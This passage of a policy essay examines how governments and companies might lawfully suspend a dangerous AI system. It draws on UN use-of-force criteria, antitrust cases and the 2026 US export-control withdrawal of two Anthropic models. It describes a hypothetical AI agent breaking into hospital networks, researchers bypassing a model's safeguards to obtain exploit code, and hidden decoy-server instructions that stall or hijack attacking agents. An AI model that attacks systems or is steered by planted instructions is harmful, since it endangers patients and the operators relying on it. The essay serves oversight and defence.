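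A mandate would be safer if it separated reversible measures from irreversible ones. Outsiders could disconnect machines at once and have a reviewer look at the evidence within a day, but they would need independent approval before destroying hardware or deleting model weights. That approval might take hours or days, during which somebody could reconnect the machines.

Quarantine works well for companies because the cloud provider can isolate a machine and leave it running. It works less well between hostile states, because a country usually can't quarantine a data centre inside another country without help from someone there. It may have to choose between damaging the building and leaving it alone.

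### The five criteria of 2004

In 2004, a high-level panel gave the United Nations five criteria for deciding when the Security Council should authorise military force. The Strategist's *When may states use force?* traces them to a 2001 report on the responsibility to protect and describes them as very widely, though not universally, accepted. Article XII addresses most of the same points, with one serious omission.

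| Criterion | What the panel asks | What Article XII does |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the harm clear and serious enough to justify force? | Assumes so for any development of superintelligence |
| Proper purpose | Is the main purpose to halt or avert the threat? | Allows no other purpose |
| Last resort | Have decision-makers explored every non-military option, with reasonable grounds to think that none will succeed? | Puts milder measures first, except in an emergency |
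| Proportional means | Are the scale, duration and intensity the minimum necessary? | Requires proportionate action but sets no maximum duration |
| Balance of consequences | Is there a reasonable chance of success, and is acting unlikely to be worse than not acting? | Has no equivalent |

The panel's version of last resort is better because it requires decision-makers to explore milder options but not to try them, so it doesn't need an exception for emergencies. On the Saturday night, they could meet this requirement in a few minutes by explaining why cancelling the agent's credentials wouldn't work.

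The panel is also more realistic about motives. It accepts that outsiders may have other purposes as long as their main one is to stop the threat. The cloud company may well be pleased to see a competitor in trouble, and nobody can prove otherwise. A mandate can forbid the company to take the competitor's clients, which is easier to enforce than a rule about its motives.

Article XII omits the balance of consequences, which resembles the earlier decision rule. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might be necessary, narrowly aimed and free of ulterior motives, and still start a war. One could read "proportionate" to cover this risk, but the risk deserves its own requirement.

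The panel looks for evidence of both the capability to cause harm and a specific intent to cause it. The website's version of MIRI's draft largely avoids the problem of intent by assuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The main limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. The assumption makes the rule easier to enforce, but it's a weak reason for an air strike, because a firm that only wanted a better translator could also exceed the limit.

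The panel thought its five criteria might make agreement in the Security Council easier and make states less tempted to bypass the Council, though it didn't expect them to produce agreement automatically. The criteria are questions without thresholds, so people who accept all five can still disagree about a particular war.

### How the Libya mandate expanded

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were preparing to assault the Libyan city of Benghazi, as the British government later told Parliament. France's foreign minister warned that there might be only hours left. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) records that ten Council members voted for Resolution 1973 and five abstained, in a meeting that lasted 55 minutes.

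The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but excluded a foreign occupation force. States had to report their actions immediately, and the Secretary-General had to report to the Council within a week and then every month. The Council promised that frozen assets would eventually benefit the Libyan people. It also barred Libyan claims for compensation over contracts that the UN's measures had disrupted.

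That was a fairly detailed mandate for an emergency, but it had no end date and didn't define when civilians would be safe. The Council could vote to lift it at any time, but France, Britain and the United States were carrying out the intervention, and each could veto a resolution to end it. Russia's ambassador, who had abstained, complained after the vote that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what their limits were. The purpose was also less settled than the text suggests. Germany's ambassador, who also abstained, said the Council intended to tell Gaddafi to give up power immediately.

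Gaddafi lost power later that year, and rebels killed him. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change", as quoted in The Week's *MPs attack David Cameron over rise of Islamic State in Libya* (2016). Most of the committee belonged to the prime minister's party. Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign* reports that the committee also blamed the lack of a plan for consequences including economic collapse, further fighting and the rise of Islamic State in north Africa.

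The British government replied that it had always aimed to protect civilians. It defended attacking military sites on the grounds that Gaddafi had failed to observe a ceasefire (Middle East Eye, *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*). It also argued that Gaddafi had the means and motive to carry out his threats, and that the intervention "undoubtedly" saved lives (Daily Monitor, *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*). The Foreign Office insisted that Britain had stayed within the UN mandate throughout. In a statement carried by WiredGov, *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a desire to protect civilians had initially driven the policy, but not that the government had understood the consequences.

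The defence is stronger than the word "drifted" suggests. If a regime keeps attacking civilians, protecting them may require destroying its army and perhaps removing the regime. But this reasoning sets no obvious limit on what outsiders may do. The companies that disconnect the agent could similarly decide that hospitals won't be safe until the security firm closes for good, because its owner might start another agent.

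Article XII's ban on regime change would have made the intervention harder to defend, and an end date would have forced a second vote. But Russia or China could have vetoed an extension while Benghazi was still in danger, or Gaddafi could have waited for the mandate to expire. Any coalition that sets a time limit takes a similar but smaller risk.

### An illustrative mandate for 72 hours

The mandate below is an illustration that nobody has adopted, and it gives nobody new legal powers. It applies to the Saturday-night case, where the firm's owner is negligent and the agent runs on known machines. It would be a poor choice against a malicious deployer with copies of the agent elsewhere. It lasts 72 hours, until Tuesday night, which gives a court two working days to intervene, but that would be far too long to suspend a service with millions of users.

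The voting members are the developer, the network provider, a hospital, an insurer and a university security team. The cloud company carries out the decision but doesn't vote. The suspension starts at 11 p.m. on Saturday if three of the five agree.

1. The danger is that the firm's agent is breaking into the networks of hospitals that are not its clients. Two hospitals have separate records that trace the break-ins to the machines listed in this mandate.
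2. The targets are the firm's account with the developer and six listed machines. The company on duty may add a machine if two members' records show the agent running on it. The pharmacy's ordering system is not a target.
3. The developer will suspend the account, the cloud company will disconnect the machines from the network, and the network provider will block their traffic to the hospitals. Nobody will delete software or model weights, search client files except to find the agent, or sell competing services to the firm's clients for six months.
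4. Members rejected two milder measures. Cancelling the agent's credentials would probably fail because nobody has a complete list, and waiting for the owner until Monday would endanger patients.
5. The suspension will end at 11 p.m. on Tuesday. Four votes can extend it once, by 24 hours.
6. It will end sooner if the firm removes the agent and the hospitals record no new break-ins for 12 hours, or if fewer than three voting members still support it.
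7. The cloud company will keep the machines switched on and copy their memory and disks before anyone changes them. An outside auditor will hold a second copy.
8. The cloud company will begin reconnecting the machines within an hour of the end and finish within four, starting with those that other customers depend on.
9. The members' common fund will pay the documented losses of the pharmacy and other bystanders within 30 days. It will also pay the firm's losses if the reviewers find that the danger was not real. A member that breaks this mandate will pay for the harm itself.
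10. Members will give the firm their reasons when the suspension starts, and publish the reasons and whatever evidence is safe to release within 24 hours. Three reviewers with no ties to the members or the firm will receive all the records by noon on Sunday and hear the firm by noon on Monday. They can end the suspension at any time, and will publish their findings within 30 days.

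## What may firms do together without a government order?

To carry out the 72-hour mandate, the companies would have to rely on the rights they already have. They can warn one another about the agent, individually enforce their own contracts with the security firm, agree to refuse the firm service, or break into the firm's machines and stop the agent themselves.

Agreeing to refuse service is legally much riskier than sharing a warning, and breaking into the system is much riskier still. A company that receives a warning can still decide what to do. An agreement to refuse service takes that freedom away, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements. Breaking in is usually a crime, even when done for a good reason.

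### Sharing a warning

In 2014 some US companies hesitated to tell competitors about hackers because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce that law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information, such as the signature of an attack, but not prices, customers or business plans. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing cyber threat information from antitrust law. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections were holding up the act's long-term renewal.

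A warning about the hospital agent fits this model well, since the addresses the agent attacks from and the passwords it has stolen are the kind of information companies share about human hackers. The warning should stick to such facts, because a company that wrongly tells the firm's suppliers that its owner is a criminal could face a defamation claim.

Companies are more nervous about dangers that don't look like ordinary hacking. Developers communicate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any start-up. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the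 outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it. Given this caution about protecting their own models, the companies are far from acting together to shut down someone else's.

The law may not be to blame. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The Just Security article argues the opposite, but its authors helped shape a bill that would create an exemption, and they concede that personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Both sides may be partly right. Most warnings are probably lawful, but a lawyer whom an engineer calls on a Saturday night may not be sure of that before Monday. Companies could avoid much of the delay by having their lawyers approve a standard warning form in advance.

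### Enforcing one's own contracts

A company can generally choose its customers, as the US Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. Cloud contracts commonly also let the provider suspend a customer whose activity threatens others. The developer could therefore close the security firm's account, and the cloud company could disconnect its machines, each under terms the firm has already accepted. The network provider may have no contract with the firm, but the hospitals can ask it to block the traffic on their own connections.

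Firms that act separately can still shut down a service. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, within about three days. Parler sued Amazon, alleging that Amazon had conspired with Twitter. A federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service and called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". Parler was offline for about a month, until it found another host.

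This route depends on each company really making its own decision. Courts don't infer an agreement just because several companies did the same thing, but they may if there is other evidence. If a group call at 10 p.m. were followed by three suspensions at 11, the firm's lawyers could cite the call and the timing as evidence of an agreement. Each company should therefore check its own evidence, write down its own reasons and choose its own time.

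This makes the assurance problem worse, because asking another company to promise to act too turns two separate decisions into an agreement.

Contracts also reach only as far as their terms, so the developer in the Brown example couldn't use this route.

### Agreeing to refuse service

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering the justification. An agreement not to deal with somebody is a *group boycott*, which courts may judge under either standard.

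The harshest precedent for an emergency coalition is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers were losing sales to cheap copies, so they agreed not to supply any shop that sold them. About 12,000 retailers joined the scheme. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful, objecting that the Guild had made itself an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments.

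An emergency coalition with investigators, reviewers and penalties would look uncomfortably similar. These safeguards may make the coalition fairer, but they also show that its members have an agreement.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave groups more room to exclude someone. A buying cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without explanation or a hearing. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed in order to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal either. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court added that a boycott can be automatically illegal only if direct competitors agreed to it.

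These later cases help the companies on the Saturday night. The developer, the cloud company and the network provider sell different things, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The security firm would then have to show that the shutdown harmed competition in some market, not just the firm. Losing one small firm for three days probably wouldn't harm competition. The cloud company's involvement is the hardest to defend because it sells a competing security agent, which is another reason to keep it out of the vote.

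The legal risk would be far greater if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse computing power to another AI developer. They compete with one another in cloud services and with the target in AI, and the target would struggle to find enough capacity elsewhere. Such an agreement closely resembles the typical illegal boycott the Court described in *Northwest*. The companies best able to stop a large AI system together would therefore also take the biggest legal risk by agreeing to do it.

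A plaintiff who wins such a case recovers three times its losses and can collect the whole amount from any one participant, who can't make the others contribute. If the suspension cost the security firm $10 million, the network provider could owe $30 million, even if it only blocked a few addresses. A 5% chance of that is an expected cost of $1.5 million, before legal fees. By contrast, cloud contracts often cap what a provider owes a customer it has wrongly suspended.

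### What if the target is dangerous or breaking the law?

US courts have not been sympathetic to companies that say they acted together to stop a criminal or a danger. The Guild argued that copying dresses was wrongful, but the Supreme Court said this wouldn't justify the boycott even if every state outlawed copying. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from dentists in Indiana who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said the insurers' unqualified reviewers were practising dentistry illegally. The Court held that competitors aren't entitled to collude to stop a practice just because it is illegal.

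A safety argument also failed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges applying the rule of reason ask how an agreement affects competition, so they can't simply weigh the lives it saves against the harm it does to competition.

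Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors act together and cite safety. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the US fire-protection association with their own recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve a plastic rival by 394 to 390. The steel makers claimed to be worried about fire. The Supreme Court later upheld a plastic-conduit maker's antitrust verdict against one of them.

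But the engineers thought competition itself was dangerous and wanted less of it, while the companies on the Saturday night want to stop break-ins, which aren't a form of competition. Any loss of competition is a side effect. The companies could also argue that removing the agent keeps their own services safe for their other customers, which is the kind of benefit the rule of reason does recognise. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. No court appears to have accepted these arguments for an AI shutdown.

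European law leaves more room for the public interest. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable.
- The agreement doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

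Around 2000, the European Commission applied this exemption to washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. A US court would have found it much harder to consider that benefit.

The exemption is harder to get for companies that enforce the law themselves. Three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them, and argued in their defence that Akcenta was operating in Slovakia without a licence. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was no excuse, because enforcing the law is a job for public authorities. The banks should have complained to those authorities instead of shutting out a competitor.

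This is the closest precedent of these cases for a joint shutdown, and it goes against the coalition. However, the banks had time to complain, and nobody was in physical danger. When an agent is inside hospital networks and no official will answer before Monday, the companies have a much better claim that acting together is indispensable. It would be harder to prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the affected market, and most hospital patients don't buy network-security services.

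### Breaking in

If the companies used one of the agent's own connections to get into the firm's machines and delete the agent, they could be committing a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter or damage someone else's computer without authorisation. It exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for victims defending themselves. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar, and the Budapest Convention commits its members to create such offences. A defendant could plead necessity, but relying on that defence would be reckless.

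Under the 2015 information-sharing law, a company may take defensive measures on its own systems, or on other people's with their written consent, but it may not use a measure that destroys or substantially harms anyone else's systems. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer after notifying the FBI, but neither passed.

One reason to ban private counterattacks, even by a hospital that can see where an attack is coming from, is that the visible source is often another victim. If Hugging Face had struck back in July 2026, it would have hit an uninvolved customer of Modal instead of OpenAI. A private counterattack could also start a fight between companies in countries whose governments barely talk to each other.

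AI agents blur the boundary between defending your own computers and damaging someone else's, because they can act on text that they read. Researchers at George Mason University showed in 2024 that hidden instructions on a decoy server could stall an attacking AI agent, or even make it give the defender access to the machine it runs on. A hospital that leaves instructions on its own server to stall an intruder is probably within the law. If the instructions instead make the agent wipe the machine it runs on, the hospital has arguably damaged someone else's computer by sending it a command.

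The crime depends on the lack of authorisation, so a deployer can avoid the problem by giving authorisation in advance, for example in a licence that lets the developer send the agent a stop command in defined circumstances. The cloud company's position is easier because it owns the machines and can disconnect them under its contract without entering any system. Microsoft had no such rights over No-IP's domains, so it needed a court order.

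### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a related form of private coordination before the present emergency proposals. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. Work would resume only after the danger had been investigated and the models met a safety threshold.

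The scheme has four versions. Felstead later assessed their legal risks, which depend on how firmly the developers bind themselves.

| Version | Who monitors the pause | Who decides that work can resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | High |
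| Mutual auditor | An auditor they all hire | The auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed by the law |

Alaga and Schuett thought voluntary pausing was the most feasible option but the least desirable, because a single developer that continued might cause severe harm. They doubted that companies would sign a binding agreement, and noted that a company could break one and pay the penalty. They found the mutual auditor particularly promising, but warned that if developers hired different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

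Felstead identifies a legal problem with pauses: the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make them work also prove that competitors have agreed to restrict their output. An emergency coalition has the same legal problem. A fixed number of votes and a promise to carry out the result make it more reliable, but they would also be the first evidence used against it in a lawsuit.

Some of the scheme, though designed for companies pausing their own work, would also work well for refusing service to someone else. Companies can agree on the trigger before anyone knows whom it will affect. They can set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, so that a system doesn't switch on and off as the evidence changes. A neutral body can collect the evidence and share it with everyone at once.

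A developer that joins a pausing scheme agrees to stop its own work, but the security firm has agreed to nothing with the coalition, so the coalition can't rely on the firm's consent. The best substitute is to write the scheme into the firm's contracts with its suppliers. No existing scheme works this way, but each supplier's terms could let it suspend a customer for up to 72 hours if a named auditor finds that the customer's agent is attacking other people. The firm would know this when it signed, and each supplier would still decide for itself whether to suspend the firm.

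A shared auditor doesn't guarantee legal safety, though. Alaga and Schuett guessed that separate agreements with a third party would avoid antitrust trouble, but added that they weren't antitrust experts. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had set room prices using the same software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data. Suppliers might face a similar claim if they all signed up to one auditor, each knowing that its rivals had done the same. They would be safer if the auditor reported only facts and left the decision to them.

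### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The statement didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Some signatories still had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

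In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He proposed that they let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate within democratic countries and eventually worldwide. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that admitting evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate, and that Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for anyone else. Joint limits on development would require coordination, and Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

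None of this authorises anyone to act against a third party. The statement is a request to governments, Amodei's proposals concern what developers do with their own models, and the Forum shares information. The evaluators could still help in an emergency because they might see warnings like those at OpenAI in May and June 2026, but they would need permission to tell outsiders.

Even talking about a slowdown led to a lawsuit. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement, and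 the plaintiffs may well lose. But the case was still active in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

Officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, also opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026.

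Guidance would help companies share warnings, but it can't stop a private lawsuit or bind a state's attorney general. Getting an official opinion on a specific plan through the usual process often takes months, so a coalition would have to submit its rules long before it needed them.

### Would the proposed exemption cover a shutdown?

The U.S. Senate bill that the Just Security authors helped to shape, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would do more. It would exempt companies that share information about serious AI security risks, as well as agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Its sponsors seem to have had developers' own models in mind, but the text doesn't limit the exemption to those. An agreement to cut off the security firm's agent would limit the use of AI, and the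 risks the bill covers include disruption of critical infrastructure and the loss of a deployer's ability to shut down its own system.

The bill says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about agreements to limit AI. A court could conclude that Congress meant to allow some boycotts, or that Congress hadn't thought about them. Congress should clarify this before passing the bill, because the same words might protect both an emergency shutdown and a cartel's attack on a new competitor.

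The conditions are sensible but demanding. Before acting, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for a reply, so they could send the notice at 10:55 on the Saturday night. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any aim other than safety was at most an "insubstantial" part of their purpose. The cloud company with the competing product might fail that test. The government could stop an action that was likely to increase the overall danger.

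Even if the bill passed, it would provide a defence only against antitrust claims. The firm could still sue for breach of contract, and breaking into its machines would still be a crime. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a record of the Senate version, lists no action after the bill was introduced on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

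For now, the companies' safest course is to share facts and let each supplier suspend the firm under its own contract. They can also go to court together, because since the 1960s the US Supreme Court has protected genuine joint requests for government action from antitrust law, even when the companies making them hope to hurt a rival. The hospitals, the developer and the network provider could therefore put their evidence in one application and ask a judge for an order that they have no legal power to issue.

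## What can a government order that firms cannot do themselves?

A judge can make an unwilling company act, which firms can't do by agreeing among themselves. On the Saturday night, a hospital in the United States could sue the security firm and ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant one without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A private applicant normally has to post security, which can cover the firm's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

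Those are good terms for a limited mandate, but the hospital has to know whom to sue, and the judge may hear only one side, as in the No-IP case. A government agency with the right powers could act without a lawsuit, give orders to several companies at once, and protect victims who don't yet know they have an intruder.

### Why states and firms need each other

The entries below are generalisations from the cases so far, and individual governments and firms will differ.

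| | A national government | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can compel companies in its jurisdiction, if a law allows it | Can enforce their own contracts and control their own equipment |
| Information | Police and intelligence reports, and whatever it can demand from firms | Logs, customer records and knowledge of how the systems work |
| Technical access | Little of its own | Direct control of accounts, models, machines and connections |
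| Speed | Hours if it already has the power, months or years if it needs a new law | Minutes for one firm, longer if several have to agree |
| Motive | Public safety, but also politics and rivalry with other states | Safety and reputation, but also profit |
| Liability | Often protected from claims for damages | Exposed to contract and antitrust claims |
| Accountability | Courts, legislatures and voters, unless it acts in secret | Courts, shareholders and customers |
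| Geographic reach | Strong at home, weak abroad | Wherever they have equipment or customers, subject to local law |

States can compel firms to act, but the firms hold the logs and controls. When the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it could use its legal power within hours but couldn't shut the models off itself. The evidence of danger came from another company, Amazon. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreign users, so everyone lost access.

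A government can order the developer, the cloud company and the network provider to act at the same time, so that none of them has to trust the others to move first or promise a competitor anything. A firm that obeys a valid order is also much easier to defend in court than one that joined a boycott. Staff at each firm still have to find the right machines, so officials should state what has to stop and by when, and let the firms propose the narrowest way to do it, even if that means a ten-minute phone call before the order goes out.

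### How the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

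The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

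Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. But Lutnick didn't explain why these two models posed that risk. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

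The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was minor. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

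Anthropic's later tests support its side of the dispute. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the outcome, so it would help to see the government's results too. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter backing Anthropic by that Sunday, though they had only two days to look into the matter.

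Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos after deciding that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which makes sense if the danger lay in who was using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

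DW reported that Lutnick justified lifting the controls by saying Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed to remove the model while Anthropic improved them.

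### Was it an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that foreign military intelligence might obtain.

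The regulation covers users from particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, so a Canadian lawyer using Fable to summarise contracts needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce issued opinions that remote access to software was not an export when no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

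The government's best reply is that distillation might eventually reveal what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. The regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a program's *object code*, the form a computer runs, as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests instead that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers to foreigners, but it could justify blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute.

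Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face when only Anthropic's description of the letter was public. The government's case looks weaker now that the letter's text is available, mainly because the countries the regulation covers don't match the people the order covers.

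### The withdrawal under the three tests

The coalition test is the easiest to apply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the most drastic measure required fewer people to agree than a routine one.

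Kessler also said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. If CAISI examined the bypass before 12 June, its findings would be a second source of evidence in addition to Amazon's, but the government has not published any. Amazon, CAISI and Anthropic might have settled whether other models could do the same thing by meeting briefly that Friday.

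The evidence on shared interest is mixed. Keeping cyber weapons from hostile intelligence services is a public good. Amazon was also an unusually credible accuser, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so it stood to lose money if the models disappeared. But Amazon sells its own AI models too, so it might also have gained from their disappearance.

The government's interests gave more cause for doubt. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that breaking with Anthropic had been right. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the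 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. It is unproven that the government acted out of revenge, but it was openly feuding with Anthropic and should have asked someone outside the feud to confirm the danger.

The order clearly fails the limited-mandate test because it had no end date, no conditions that Anthropic could meet, and no compensation for customers. It was also badly matched to the danger. On paper, it barred a Canadian lawyer from using the model for anything but did not stop an American criminal from using the bypass. Lifting it also required cooperation on future models, which had nothing to do with the bypass.

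The decision rule gives a similar answer. Suppose there was a 10% chance that hackers would use the bypass to do $10 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If losing it cost just 100 million of them ten cents each per day, the nineteen-day withdrawal cost $190 million. It was then worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 19% of the expected damage, and it would prevent very little if hackers could get the same help from half a dozen other models.

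In the government's defence, officials couldn't have known all this at 5 p.m. on the Friday. A credible company had shown them a way around the safeguards of a very capable new model, and a White House official told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The nineteen-day suspension was not easy to defend, but a 48-hour suspension while CAISI tested the bypass on other models would have been.

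### From an emergency order to a licensing system

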